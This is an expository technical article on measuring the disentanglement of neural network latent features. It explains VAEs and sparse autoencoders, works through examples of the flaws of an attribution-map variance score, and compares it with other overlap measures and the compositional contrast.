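# Measuring the disentanglement of latent features with attribution maps and independence scores

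## What disentanglement means and what a measure of it can look at

A neural network turns its input into numbers before it produces an output. Each of these numbers is a *latent feature*. A *factor* is a property of the data that can vary, such as size or colour. Researchers call latent features disentangled when each one captures a single factor. In a network that processes pictures of fruit, for example, one feature might vary with the size of the fruit and another with its colour. Disentangled features are easier for people to interpret, and they let a designer change only the colour in a generated picture by changing one number.

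Researchers agree on little beyond this intuition. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no formal definition is widely accepted. Papers use "disentanglement" for several properties that need different measurements.

The differences are easiest to see on a dataset whose factors are fully known. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is one such dataset, published as a "unit test" for disentanglement. Each 64-by-64-pixel image shows one white shape on a black background. A program drew the images from five varying factors: shape (square, ellipse or heart), size (6 values), orientation (40 values), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). The official list includes colour as a sixth factor, but it is always white. Every combination occurs exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32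 × 32 = 737,280 images. The factors are therefore independent in an image picked at random, so learning that the shape is a heart gives no clue to its size or position. The dataset stores the factor values for every image, so a researcher can compare any latent feature with the true factor values.

An *encoder* is the part of a model that maps an input to latent features. On dSprites, it might reduce an image's 4,096 pixel values to six numbers, as in the experiments in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022). Ideally, one number changes with horizontal position, another with size, and so on. In an entangled encoder, a single number might rise both when the shape grows and when it moves to the right.

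### Two kinds of autoencoder

Most encoders in this field learn without factor labels. The usual method pairs the encoder with a *decoder*, which maps latent features back to an input, and trains the two together as an *autoencoder* to reproduce the original input. The review *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) explains that a narrow middle layer prevents the network from simply copying its input and forces it to learn a compact description.

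The *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, adds noise to that middle layer. For each latent feature the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The model then draws the feature's value from the normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the decoder reconstructs the image from the drawn values. Training maximises

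$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

Here x is the image, z is the vector of latent features, and q(z|x) is the distribution the encoder outputs for that image. The left-hand term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well. The right-hand term is a penalty given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q(z|x) and a fixed reference distribution p(z), normally a set of independent standard normal variables. This divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. For one feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and a feature with those values for every image carries no information. A feature with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 has a penalty of about 0.82 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits).

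Kingma and Welling's objective corresponds to a weight β of 1. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, proposed larger values, hypothesizing that a stronger penalty would encourage the model to give independent factors separate features. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, tried this on images of a blurred blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The model spread the two factors over four latent features when β was 1, but used only two features when β was 150.

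They also trained a simplified model on dSprites that received the true factors through a channel of adjustable capacity. Below about 5 nats the channel carried only position, because a reconstruction in the wrong place gets many pixels wrong. It began to carry size at around 6 nats, and the reconstructions showed the correct rotation only near 24. They build on this result to explain β-VAE, arguing that factors differ in how much they improve the reconstruction, and that a model that can set the precision of each latent feature separately does better when it keeps those factors in separate features. A high β makes reconstructions blurrier and can also switch features off altogether. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), a β of 4 on dSprites could switch off three to five of ten latent features.

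*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) serve a different purpose. A researcher trains one on the internal activations of a network that already exists, typically a language model. Single neurons in such networks often respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has neurons and therefore assigns them to overlapping directions in the space of activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover those directions. Their SAE takes an activation vector x and computes

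$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent feature cᵢ is either zero (off) or positive. When feature i is active, it adds cᵢ times the vector fᵢ to the reconstruction. This vector is a row of the matrix M and is usually called the *decoder direction*. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which is α times the sum of the cᵢ. If only features 2 and 4 are active, at values 2 and 0.5, the reconstruction is 2f₂ + 0.5f₄ and the penalty is 2.5α. The penalty keeps most features off most of the time. For example, one feature that Cunningham and colleagues examined was active mainly on apostrophes.

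Their encoder and decoder share the matrix M. In many later designs, the encoder has its own matrix, as it does in the definition given by the textbook-style *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In either design, an SAE has more latent features than the activation vector has entries, but only a few of them are active on each input. A VAE instead compresses its input into a small number of features.

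### Four properties under one name

The words "disentangled" and "independent" cover at least four properties of latent features.

| Property | What it requires | What a measure examines | Known factors needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical independence | One feature's value gives no information about another's | Feature values over many inputs | No |
| One factor per feature | Each feature follows a single factor | Feature values beside factor values | Yes |
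| Separate input parts | Features depend on different pixels or words | Attribution maps for the same input | No |
| Separate effects | Changing one feature leaves alone what the others control | Outputs before and after the change | Not to make the change, but usually to identify its effects |

**Statistical independence** means that the joint distribution of the features equals the product of their separate distributions: for two features, p(z₁, z₂) = p(z₁)p(z₂). The simplest check is *correlation*, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two variables follow a straight line. Correlation can miss dependence of any other shape. *Mutual information* does not have this weakness. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning the other:

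$$I(z_1; z_2) = \sum_{z_1, z_2} p(z_1,z_2)\,\log \frac{p(z_1,z_2)}{p(z_1)\,p(z_2)} .$$

Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent. Suppose z₁ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and z₂ = z₁². The correlation is zero, because −1 and 1 give the same z₂. The mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty about z₂, because z₁ determines z₂.

Mutual information also clarifies what β does in a VAE. Locatello and colleagues show that the penalty, averaged over the dataset, splits into two parts. One is the mutual information between images and features. The other is the divergence between the overall distribution of the features and the reference distribution, whose components are independent. A larger β therefore reduces the information that the features carry and pushes them towards statistical independence, but neither part of the penalty involves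 the true factors.

By disentanglement, most papers mean **one factor per feature**, which can be stated in two ways: a change in a single feature corresponds to a change in a single factor, or a change in a single factor changes only one feature. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, trace both versions through the literature. An encoder can satisfy the first and fail the second. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, give the example of a shape's angle that two features encode as its sine and cosine. Each feature follows one factor, but turning the shape changes both features. This is arguably better than encoding the angle as a single number, which has to jump when the shape completes a full turn.

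Carbonneau and colleagues call the two versions *modularity* and *compactness*, respectively, and add a third requirement, *explicitness*, which means that the factor values can be recovered from the features. They sort the existing measures into three families. Intervention-based measures hold a factor fixed and check which features stay constant. Predictor-based measures train a model to predict factors from features and inspect which features it uses. Information-based measures estimate mutual information between each feature and each factor. The best-known scores, MIG, DCI and MCC, all require the factor values.

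**Separate input parts** concerns which parts of an input the features depend on. Measuring it requires *attribution maps*, which score each part of an input by how much a chosen output depends on it. Researchers mostly use attribution methods to explain classifiers, where the chosen output is a class score. Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, instead treat each latent feature as an output, which gives one map per feature. Their variance score summarises how much those maps differ. They compare three attribution methods, and Crabbé and van der Schaar apply a fourth, Gradient SHAP, to individual latent features.

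The *gradient* is the derivative of the feature with respect to each pixel, or how fast the feature would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. For the three-pixel image x = (1, 0, 1), where 1 is white and 0 is black, the latent feature z = 2x₁ − x₂ has gradient (2, −1, 0).

*Activation times gradient* multiplies the value of each pixel, or the activation of each hidden unit, by the derivative of z with respect to it. For the pixels, this gives (2, 0, 0). The second pixel gets 0 because it is black, even though brightening it would lower z.

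*Grad-CAM* works on a convolutional layer, whose activations form a stack of small grids, called channels, laid out like the image. It averages the gradient over each channel to get that channel's weight, takes the weighted sum of the channels, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The maps are coarse because each grid cell covers a whole patch of pixels.

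*Gradient SHAP* compares the input with one or more baseline inputs, such as a black image or other images from the dataset. It averages the gradient at random points between the input and baseline, then multiplies by the difference between the two. The scores sum approximately to the feature's value on the input minus its average value on the baselines. In the three-pixel example, a black baseline gives (2, 0, 0) and a white baseline gives (0, 1, 0). Both results are correct, but they mark different pixels because they compare the input with different baselines. The method and its settings can therefore affect how much two features' maps appear to overlap, even when the features themselves do not change.

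**Separate effects** concerns what happens after the encoder. In a VAE, a researcher can encode an image, move one latent feature through a range of values while holding the others fixed, and view the decoder's output. Burgess and colleagues used such traversals, from −3 to 3, to inspect their blob models. The corresponding operation in a language model is steering, which means changing a feature's value while the model runs and recording how the output changes. The property holds if, for example, raising a feature for positive sentiment doesn't change the text's tense.

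### Why one property does not guarantee another

Statistically independent features can still mix factors. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are independent standard normal factors, and an encoder outputs z₁ = (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and z₂ = (v₁ − v₂)/√2. The two features are also independent standard normal variables, so any test of independence gives a perfect result, yet each feature depends equally on both factors. Higgins and colleagues made the same point about principal component analysis and independent component analysis, which produce independent components that generally do not correspond to the factors.

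Locatello and colleagues proved a much more general version. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. A method that has only the images cannot distinguish the original factors from the mixed ones unless it builds in assumptions about the model and the data. Such assumptions may hold in practice, so a method can still succeed, but independence alone is never sufficient evidence of disentanglement. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018) instead uses a definition without statistics, in which two transformations of the data are disentangled if they modify different components of the latent representation.

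Disentangled features also need not be independent. When the factors themselves depend on each other, features that follow them perfectly must do so as well. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of a feature that encodes the shape of a banana, which also carries information about colour because most bananas are yellow. They propose to require only that a feature hold no *further* information about other factors once its own factor is known, or I(Zⱼ; other factors | Yᵢ) = 0, where Zⱼ is the feature and Yᵢ its factor. A perfect shape feature meets this requirement even though it is not independent of the colour feature. The causal definition in *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) likewise allows correlated features to count as disentangled, provided that they correspond to properties that do not cause one another.

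Features that each follow a single factor can still depend on the same parts of the input. In dSprites, as Crabbé and van der Schaar point out, both the position and the size of a shape are visible at its edges, so a feature that follows position and one that follows size can depend on the same pixels. Separate pixels, in turn, don't guarantee one factor per feature or statistical independence. If one feature counts the white pixels in the left half of a dSprites image and another counts those in the right half, their attribution maps never overlap. But each count varies with both the size and the horizontal position of the shape, and the counts are statistically dependent because a shape that lies wholly on the left leaves the right half black.

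Whether features have separate effects depends on how the rest of the network uses them, and none of the other measurements examines this. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found SAE features in language models that mostly followed a single concept, but steering one of them often changed several concepts in the output. Conversely, a decoder for fruit pictures might draw a red banana correctly when someone changes only the colour feature, even though shape and colour are strongly dependent in the data.

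### Why researchers use proxies

The only direct way to test whether each feature matches a true factor is to compare the features with the true factors, which are rarely known outside synthetic data. They are known for dSprites because a program drew the images. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences from a grammar, which let them label every sentence for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, but they acknowledge that these sentences are far narrower in range than ordinary text. Burgess and colleagues consider it unrealistic to know the factors in advance for most real-world data.

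Someone must decide what the factors are before anyone can label them. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an electrical circuit that has four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Two physical laws connect them, so only two can vary freely. An encoder with features for temperature and current captures all the information about the circuit, and so does one with a feature for each of the four quantities. The right list of factors depends on what the features are for, and it cannot be determined from the data.

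This is even harder with a pretrained language model, because nobody knows even how many factors to look for. Researchers therefore measure a *proxy*, a quantity that is easier to obtain than disentanglement itself. The overlap of attribution maps, the statistical dependence between features and the angles between decoder directions can all be computed from the network and, at most, unlabelled inputs. Carbonneau and colleagues reviewed only measures that require known factors because, they said, very few others existed.

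## Scoring the overlap of attribution maps

It seems natural that two latent features capturing different properties of an image should depend on different parts of it. Bertolini and colleagues built their variance score on this idea. They reason that disentangled features are independent, so their attribution maps should not overlap much, though they accept that two independent features can have very similar maps on a particular image. Because their measure departs from the usual definition of disentanglement, they call the property it measures *conciseness*.

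### How the variance score works

The calculation starts from an encoder with N latent features:

1. Choose a layer of the encoder. One part of the network now maps the image to that layer's activations, and the rest maps those activations to the N latent features.
2. Treating each latent feature as an output, compute its attribution to the layer's activations. In a convolutional layer, this gives one small grid of values per channel.
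3. Combine the channels into a single grid for each feature, for example by averaging the values or their absolute values. A plain average lets opposite signs cancel: the values −1, 1, 0 and 0 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 0.5.
4. Rescale each feature's grid to the range from 0 to 1.
5. At each position in the grid, take the variance of the N values, one from each feature.
6. Average these variances over all positions.

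If aᵢ(p) is the rescaled value for feature i at position p, and there are P positions, the score for an image x is

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i(p)-\bar a(p)\right)^2,$$

where ā(p) is the average over features at that position. Suppose two features have the grids (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) over three positions. Rescaling turns them into (1, 0.25, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1). The variances at the three positions are 0.25, 0.016 and 0.25, so the score is about 0.17.

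The score cannot exceed 1/4 because, by Popoviciu's inequality, the variance of a quantity between m and M is at most (M − m)²/4. The maximum is reached only if half of the values at a position are 0 and the other half are 1. Bertolini and colleagues point out that this maximum does not depend on N, and conclude that the score can be used to compare encoders with different numbers of features. They consider the encoder with the higher score more concise.

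### Maps that never overlap get a low score

Since the argument for the score is that maps should not overlap, maps with no overlap at all ought to score well. This is easy to check with maps that contain only zeros (off) and ones (on). If k of the N maps are on at a position, the variance there is

$$\frac{k}{N}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right).$$

If the N maps tile the input, so that every position is on in exactly one map, then k = 1 everywhere and the score is (1/N)(1 − 1/N). With two features this equals the maximum, 1/4, but it falls quickly as N grows.

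| Features (N) | Score when no maps overlap | Highest possible score | Typical overlap of two maps at the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.0019 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The last column gives the *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area where both maps are on divided by the area where at least one is. The score reaches its ceiling only when every position is on in half of the maps. If every pair of maps also shares the same amount, the IoU is (N − 2)/(3N − 2), which approaches 1/3 for large N. The case N = 4 fits on a grid of six positions, one for each pair of features, where each position is on only in the two maps of its pair. Each map covers three positions, and any two maps share one position and together cover five, so their IoU is 1/5. Every position is on in two of the four maps, so the score is 0.25. Four maps that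 do not overlap score only 0.1875.

The reason becomes clear when the variance is written in terms of pairs:

$$\mathrm{Var}_i[a_i(p)] = \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(a_i(p)-a_j(p)\right)^2 .$$

The variance is high where many pairs of maps differ. Two maps that are both off at a position count as agreeing, just as two that are both on do. When 512 maps tile the input, one map is on at any given position and the other 511 are off, so nearly all pairs agree and the variance is close to zero.

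Exchanging on and off in every map therefore leaves the score unchanged. If 512 maps each cover the whole input except for one tile, with a different tile for each map, any two maps have an IoU of 0.996, yet the score is again 0.0019. Duplicate maps can also score well. If 256 features share a map that covers the left half of an image and the other 256 share one that covers the right half, the score reaches its maximum, although about half of all pairs are identical.

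A score of zero means that all the maps are identical. A low score above zero can mean that the maps overlap either very little or almost completely, and a high score with many features means that they overlap substantially.

The score has the same problem when attributions take intermediate values. In their appendix, Bertolini and colleagues show that values between 0 and 1 with mean m have a variance of at most m(1 − m). They use this bound to show that taking the variance across features gives sparser heat maps than averaging absolute values, but it also implies that the variance must be low wherever only a few features have a high value. Their small worked examples divide by N − 1 instead of N when computing a variance. Maps that tile the input would then score exactly 1/N, but this makes no practical difference for 512 features.

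### Three trained and three random networks

Bertolini and colleagues computed the score at successive layers of three image classifiers. They compared a version of each classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a version with random weights. The latent features were the outputs of the last convolutional or pooling layer: 512 in ResNet18, 2,048 in Inception V3 and 9,216 in AlexNet. They computed the attribution maps as activation times gradient, averaged the channels, and turned each rescaled map into zeros and ones at a threshold of 0.5.

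ResNet18 and Inception V3 scored close to 1/4 on average, whether trained or random. The random AlexNet averaged about 75% of the ceiling, and the trained one scored far lower. Bertolini and colleagues attribute this drop to AlexNet's many features, which they expect to be redundant and therefore more entangled. They see the experiment as evidence that conciseness correlates with disentanglement.

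The results do not support that conclusion well. A score near 1/4 means that close to half of the maps are on at almost every position, so two maps chosen at random are both on over about a quarter of the image. The features of ResNet18 and Inception V3 therefore do not have the separate maps that motivated the score. The random networks also count against the conclusion, because two of the three score about as high as possible despite having learned nothing about the factors in photographs. Bertolini and colleagues assume that random networks tend to maximise conciseness as far as the architecture allows. If so, conciseness is largely present before a network learns anything.

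AlexNet's low score is ambiguous. If the share of maps that are on is the same at every position, a score at 75% of the ceiling means that this share is either one quarter or three quarters. A further drop could mean that the maps shrank and overlap less, or that they grew and overlap more. AlexNet also differs from the other networks in more than its number of features. Its 9,216 features are 256 channels on a 6-by-6 grid, so each belongs to one location, whereas each feature of ResNet18 and Inception V3 is an average over the whole image. The experiment did not vary the number of features within one architecture.

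Rescaling may also explain some of the high scores. Suppose it sets each map's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1. The map (−1, 0, 0, 2) becomes (0, 0.33, 0.33, 1), and a threshold of 0.5 turns it into (0, 0, 0, 1). The map (−2, 0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.67, 0.67, 1) and then (0, 1, 1, 1). Neither feature depends on the two middle positions, but those positions are 0 in the first thresholded map and 1 in the second. If half of a network's features have a larger negative peak than positive peak, positions that no feature depends on contribute the maximum variance.

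A feature z and its negative −z are an extreme case. They carry the same information, but this procedure makes their maps exact complements (except where a value is exactly 0.5), and the pair scores 1/4.

### Training with the score as an extra objective

In another experiment, Bertolini and colleagues trained an autoencoder and a linear classifier together on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct each image, and the classifier learned to predict the digit from the latent features. They also rewarded a high variance score, computed at the second convolutional layer after every twentieth batch. The encoder needed a smooth activation function instead of ReLU because training on a gradient-based score requires second derivatives, which are zero for a function made of straight pieces.

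The table gives the test accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs, for encoders with 2 to 10 latent features.

| Weight of the variance score | 2 features | 3 features | 5 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 88.3 ± 0.7 | 93.7 ± 0.3 | 97.2 ± 0.2 | 97.7 ± 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 88.6 ± 0.9 | 94.8 ± 0.8 | 97.6 ± 0.1 | 98.0 ± 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 88.5 ± 1.0 | 94.5 ± 0.7 | 97.4 ± 0.2 | 98.0 ± 0.2 |
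| 1.0 | 88.7 ± 0.9 | 94.7 ± 0.6 | 97.5 ± 0.2 | 97.8 ± 0.2 |

Adding the extra objective improved results in all twelve comparisons, but only one gain exceeded a percentage point, and several were smaller than the spread between runs. Increasing the objective's weight a hundredfold made no consistent difference. Bertolini and colleagues suggest that the score helps larger encoders by reducing redundancy, although the largest gains came with three features. The extra objective raised training time from 12 seconds to between 18 and 22 seconds per pass through the data.

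The objective's effect on the maps is also unclear. With ten features, maps that never overlap score only 0.09, so training a model to maximise the score should make its maps overlap. Bertolini and colleagues report the accuracy of these models but not how much their maps overlap or whether their features correspond to separate factors such as slant and stroke thickness.

Neither the paper nor its appendix compares the variance score with known factors, which is the most important test. One could do this with a dataset such as dSprites by training many encoders, ranking them by the variance score, and checking whether the ranking agrees with a score that uses the true factor values. Until someone does, the link between conciseness and disentanglement is supported only by the original intuition and AlexNet's drop.

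### The attribution method and the layer

The score also depends on whether the attribution maps show what the network has learned. Bertolini and colleagues examined this with a different measure, the *noise score*. They combined the maps of all features into one and took the average absolute difference between the combined map for a real image and the one for an image of random pixels. They computed this score for trained and random versions of ResNet18, averaging over 50 images.

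With activation times gradient, the noise score barely distinguished the trained network from the random one in early layers, though the gap widened in deeper layers. Grad-CAM did poorly except in the deepest layers. The plain gradient separated the two networks even in early layers. Bertolini and colleagues did not compare attribution methods this way for the variance score. But both scores start from the same maps, and if the maps barely reflect the learned weights, neither score is much evidence of what the network learned.

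The noise score has stronger evidence behind it than the variance score, but that evidence concerns how informative the features are. When Bertolini and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet18 at a time, some networks still classified fairly well (64% accuracy after randomising layer 12, against 74% for the intact network), while most fell below 5%. Ranking the networks by noise score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy (rank correlation 0.91). On MNIST, the score also fell steadily as they added more noise to the test images (rank correlation 0.99 between the relative drop and the amount of noise).

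Activation times gradient is weak in early layers because the input itself supplies much of the map's structure. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of Inception V3 with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. When they multiplied the gradient by the input, the outline of a bird remained visible even after they had randomised several blocks of layers. The input's influence is especially strong in images with a black background, since black pixels always get a score of zero. On a dSprites image, every feature's pixel-level map would lie entirely within the white shape, so the maps would overlap even if the features follow different factors.

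Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identify another reason for similar maps. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to a pixel, nothing computed from those layers can depend on it, so a faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero even when the upper layers have random weights. Two features of one encoder also share its lower layers, so a pixel that those layers ignore should score near zero in both maps.

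Binder and colleagues also show that noise can make maps dissimilar. They examined the structural similarity index, which compares two images patch by patch and depends on how their pixel values vary together. Maps of pure noise get some of the lowest similarity values, even after normalisation. Gradients in ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so gradient maps can look very different from one another for reasons unrelated to what the features capture. Noise also produces a high variance score. If each of 512 maps is on at a random half of the positions, the expected score is 0.2495, just below the ceiling.

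The choice of baseline also affects the overlap. *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings* (Klein, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) compares two methods for computing maps from MNIST images to single features of a VAE. *Integrated gradients* use a single baseline image, while *expected gradients* average over many, as Gradient SHAP can. Expected gradients can mark places where something is absent, such as the empty area around a digit, but integrated gradients with a black baseline cannot. Two features' maps can therefore both be blank in the background under integrated gradients but differ there under expected gradients.

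No test settles which attribution method to trust. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did badly when they randomised the weights. It was better than the plain gradient, however, at predicting how the output would change when they blurred parts of the image. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome of randomisation tests also depends on the randomisation technique.

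### Other measures of overlap

Most alternatives to the variance score compare two maps at a time and average over pairs.

Crabbé and van der Schaar measure overlap with the Pearson correlation between two maps, position by position. In their tests on VAEs, increasing β did not reliably lower this correlation. They also give a rough scale for the values. When they compared whole encoders trained on MNIST for different tasks, such as removing noise or filling in missing parts, the correlations between the encoders' maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. They cite earlier work that found similar correlations between where two people look in the same picture.

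*Cosine similarity* multiplies two maps position by position, adds up the products and divides by the product of the maps' Euclidean norms. It resembles Pearson correlation but does not subtract each map's average first. Intersection over union (IoU) requires on/off maps and ignores every position where both maps are off.

Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, use a difference measure that reaches its maximum when there is no overlap. They run a traversal of each latent feature of a VAE and record how much each reconstructed pixel or table column varies. This gives feature k a profile Aₖ of non-negative numbers. The separation of two profiles is

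$$d(k,j)=\frac{\sum_p |A_k(p)-A_j(p)|}{\sum_p \left(A_k(p)+A_j(p)\right)} .$$

The pairwise score is 1 if the two profiles never overlap and 0 if they are identical. Lang and colleagues average it over all pairs, giving more weight to pairs with larger values. They then multiply the average by two correction factors, which lower it when the features leave much of the input unaffected or when one or two features carry nearly all the signal. The formula also works for attribution maps, although these describe what each feature depends on in the input, while Lang and colleagues' profiles describe what each feature changes in the decoder's output.

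The table shows these measures for four small sets of on/off maps, each with four maps over four positions. Every entry except the variance score is an average over the six pairs of maps, and the last column leaves out Lang and colleagues' correction factors.

| The four maps | Variance score | Pearson | Cosine | IoU | Separation d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is on at a single position of its own | 0.19 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
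| Each is on everywhere except at a position of its own | 0.19 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Two cover the left half, two the right half | 0.25 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| All four cover the left half | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last three measures distinguish maps that never overlap from maps that overlap almost everywhere. The average Pearson correlation is the same for three very different sets, because subtracting each map's average makes "both off" count as much as "both on". Looking at each pair's correlation separately would help in the third row, where two of the six correlations are 1 and four are −1.

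Lang and colleagues also compared their index with known factors, which few developers of label-free scores have done. They trained six kinds of VAE on a synthetic table with 15 columns and four factors, and compared a version of their index, restricted to as many features as there were factors, with two established scores that use the true factors. Their own model came first on all three. They describe the relationship as monotonic, meaning that a higher index always goes with a higher factor-based score, but their results do not quite fit that description. β-VAE had by far the lowest index (0.41), yet it reached 0.90 on the score that Higgins and colleagues had introduced, ahead of another variant, DIP-VAE-I, which had an index of 0.66 and a score of 0.84. On a larger table with 100 columns, β-VAE came last on all three measures, and the other five models scored 0.99 or 1.00 on both factor-based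 scores, so those scores barely distinguish them.

The index was low for every model on real images, at most 0.18 on MNIST and 0.12 on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. Yet Lang and colleagues identified features in the face model that mainly controlled hair, skin tone and the direction of the head. Changes in these properties affect many of the same pixels.

### Signs and thresholds

Whether two features appear to use the same pixels can depend on how the overlap measure treats negative values. The maps (1, −1, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0, 0) mark the same two positions with opposite signs. Their Pearson correlation is −1, but it becomes 1 if one takes absolute values first. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar effect in real networks. They used rank correlation, which compares the order of the values, to measure the similarity between gradient-times-input maps from a trained network and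 a partly random one. The correlation stayed high with absolute values, but with the signs kept, it dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

Pearson and rank correlation can also disagree. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the final layer of its image classifier, compares the attribution maps from before and after, and reports greater similarity by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation.

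IoU needs a threshold, and a small change in the threshold can change the score a lot. For example, at a threshold of 0.5, the maps (1, 0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6, 1) have an IoU of 0, because one covers the first two positions and the other covers the last two. At a threshold of 0.3, each map covers three positions, and they share two of the four positions covered in total, so the IoU is 0.5.

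### Comparing maps with parts that experts marked

All of these measures compare a network's maps with each other. *Less Is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) instead compares maps with the parts of a bird that experts use to identify its species. It uses 300 photographs, 60 for each of two waxwing and three sparrow species. An annotator followed an identification guide to outline two to four distinguishing parts per species, such as a yellow belly or white wing stripes.

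The network was a ResNet-34 trained to classify 200 bird species. Kondapaneni and colleagues used an attribution method that traces the network's decision back through one chosen neuron at a time, which gives each neuron its own map. For every marked part, they computed the IoU with each map and kept the highest value. They selected the threshold for each method and species on separate images. On a scale from 0 to 255, the best thresholds ranged from 100 to 200 for Grad-CAM and from 25 to 100 for the maps of the 300 most relevant neurons.

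Those 300 neurons matched the marked parts best on average, partly because more maps offer more chances of a good match. The ten most relevant neurons alone did much worse. Their maps tended to mark the same part of the bird, so the neurons that matter most to a decision can have overlapping maps. Kondapaneni and colleagues then compressed the 300 maps into ten using *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which approximates each map as a sum of a few shared components without any subtraction. These ten components came second overall, ahead of Grad-CAM and the other methods that produce maps for whole layers.

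A feature can have a low IoU in this test without being entangled. In the Bohemian waxwing, the experts' "white wing stripes" consist of two stripes, and the method assigned one map to each. If the stripes are equally large and a map covers one of them perfectly, its IoU with the marked part is 0.5. The opposite happened with the white-crowned sparrow, where a single map covered both the orange beak and the black-striped crown, which the experts list separately. A map that perfectly covers two equally large parts also has an IoU of 0.5 with each.

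The network had learned only from species names, so its training did not require it to divide a bird the way experts do. Some groups of maps that matched none of the parts the annotator had outlined did match other features described in the guide, such as the white wingbars of the white-throated sparrow.

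## When features should affect separate parts of the input

Bertolini and colleagues based their variance score on an intuition about overlap, without a proof. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof for a narrower case, in which each group of latent features describes one object, the objects occupy different pixels, and overlap refers to the decoder's output. Under these and a few other conditions, a model must give each object its own group of features.

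### The compositional contrast

Brady and colleagues call each group of features a *slot*. In a picture of a square and a heart, one slot might hold the square's position, size and colour, and another the heart's. A decoder is *compositional* if each pixel of an image depends on at most one slot. The pixels that belong to a slot can differ between images, because objects move.

The *compositional contrast* measures departures from this condition. For each pixel and each slot, one computes the gradient of the pixel's value with respect to the numbers in the slot and takes its norm (its length). One then multiplies the norms for every pair of slots and adds up the products over all pixels:

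$$C(f,z)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}\left\|\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k}(z)\right\|\,\left\|\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j}(z)\right\| .$$

Here fₙ is the value of pixel n, and z_k is slot k. No product can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every product is zero, which means no pixel has a non-zero gradient for two different slots. Conversely, if each pixel depends on at most one slot, every product has a zero factor. The contrast is therefore zero for all values of z exactly when the decoder is compositional.

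The table uses an example image with three pixels and two objects, each object described by a single number. It compares a decoder in which the objects affect separate pixels with one in which both affect the middle pixel.

| Pixel | Value, no shared pixel | Product of norms | Value, one shared pixel | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2z₁ | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2z₁ | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| 2 | z₁ | 1 × 0 = 0 | z₁ + 4z₂ | 1 × 4 = 4 |
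| 3 | 3z₂ | 0 × 3 = 0 | 3z₂ | 0 × 3 = 0 |
| Contrast | | 0 | | 4 |

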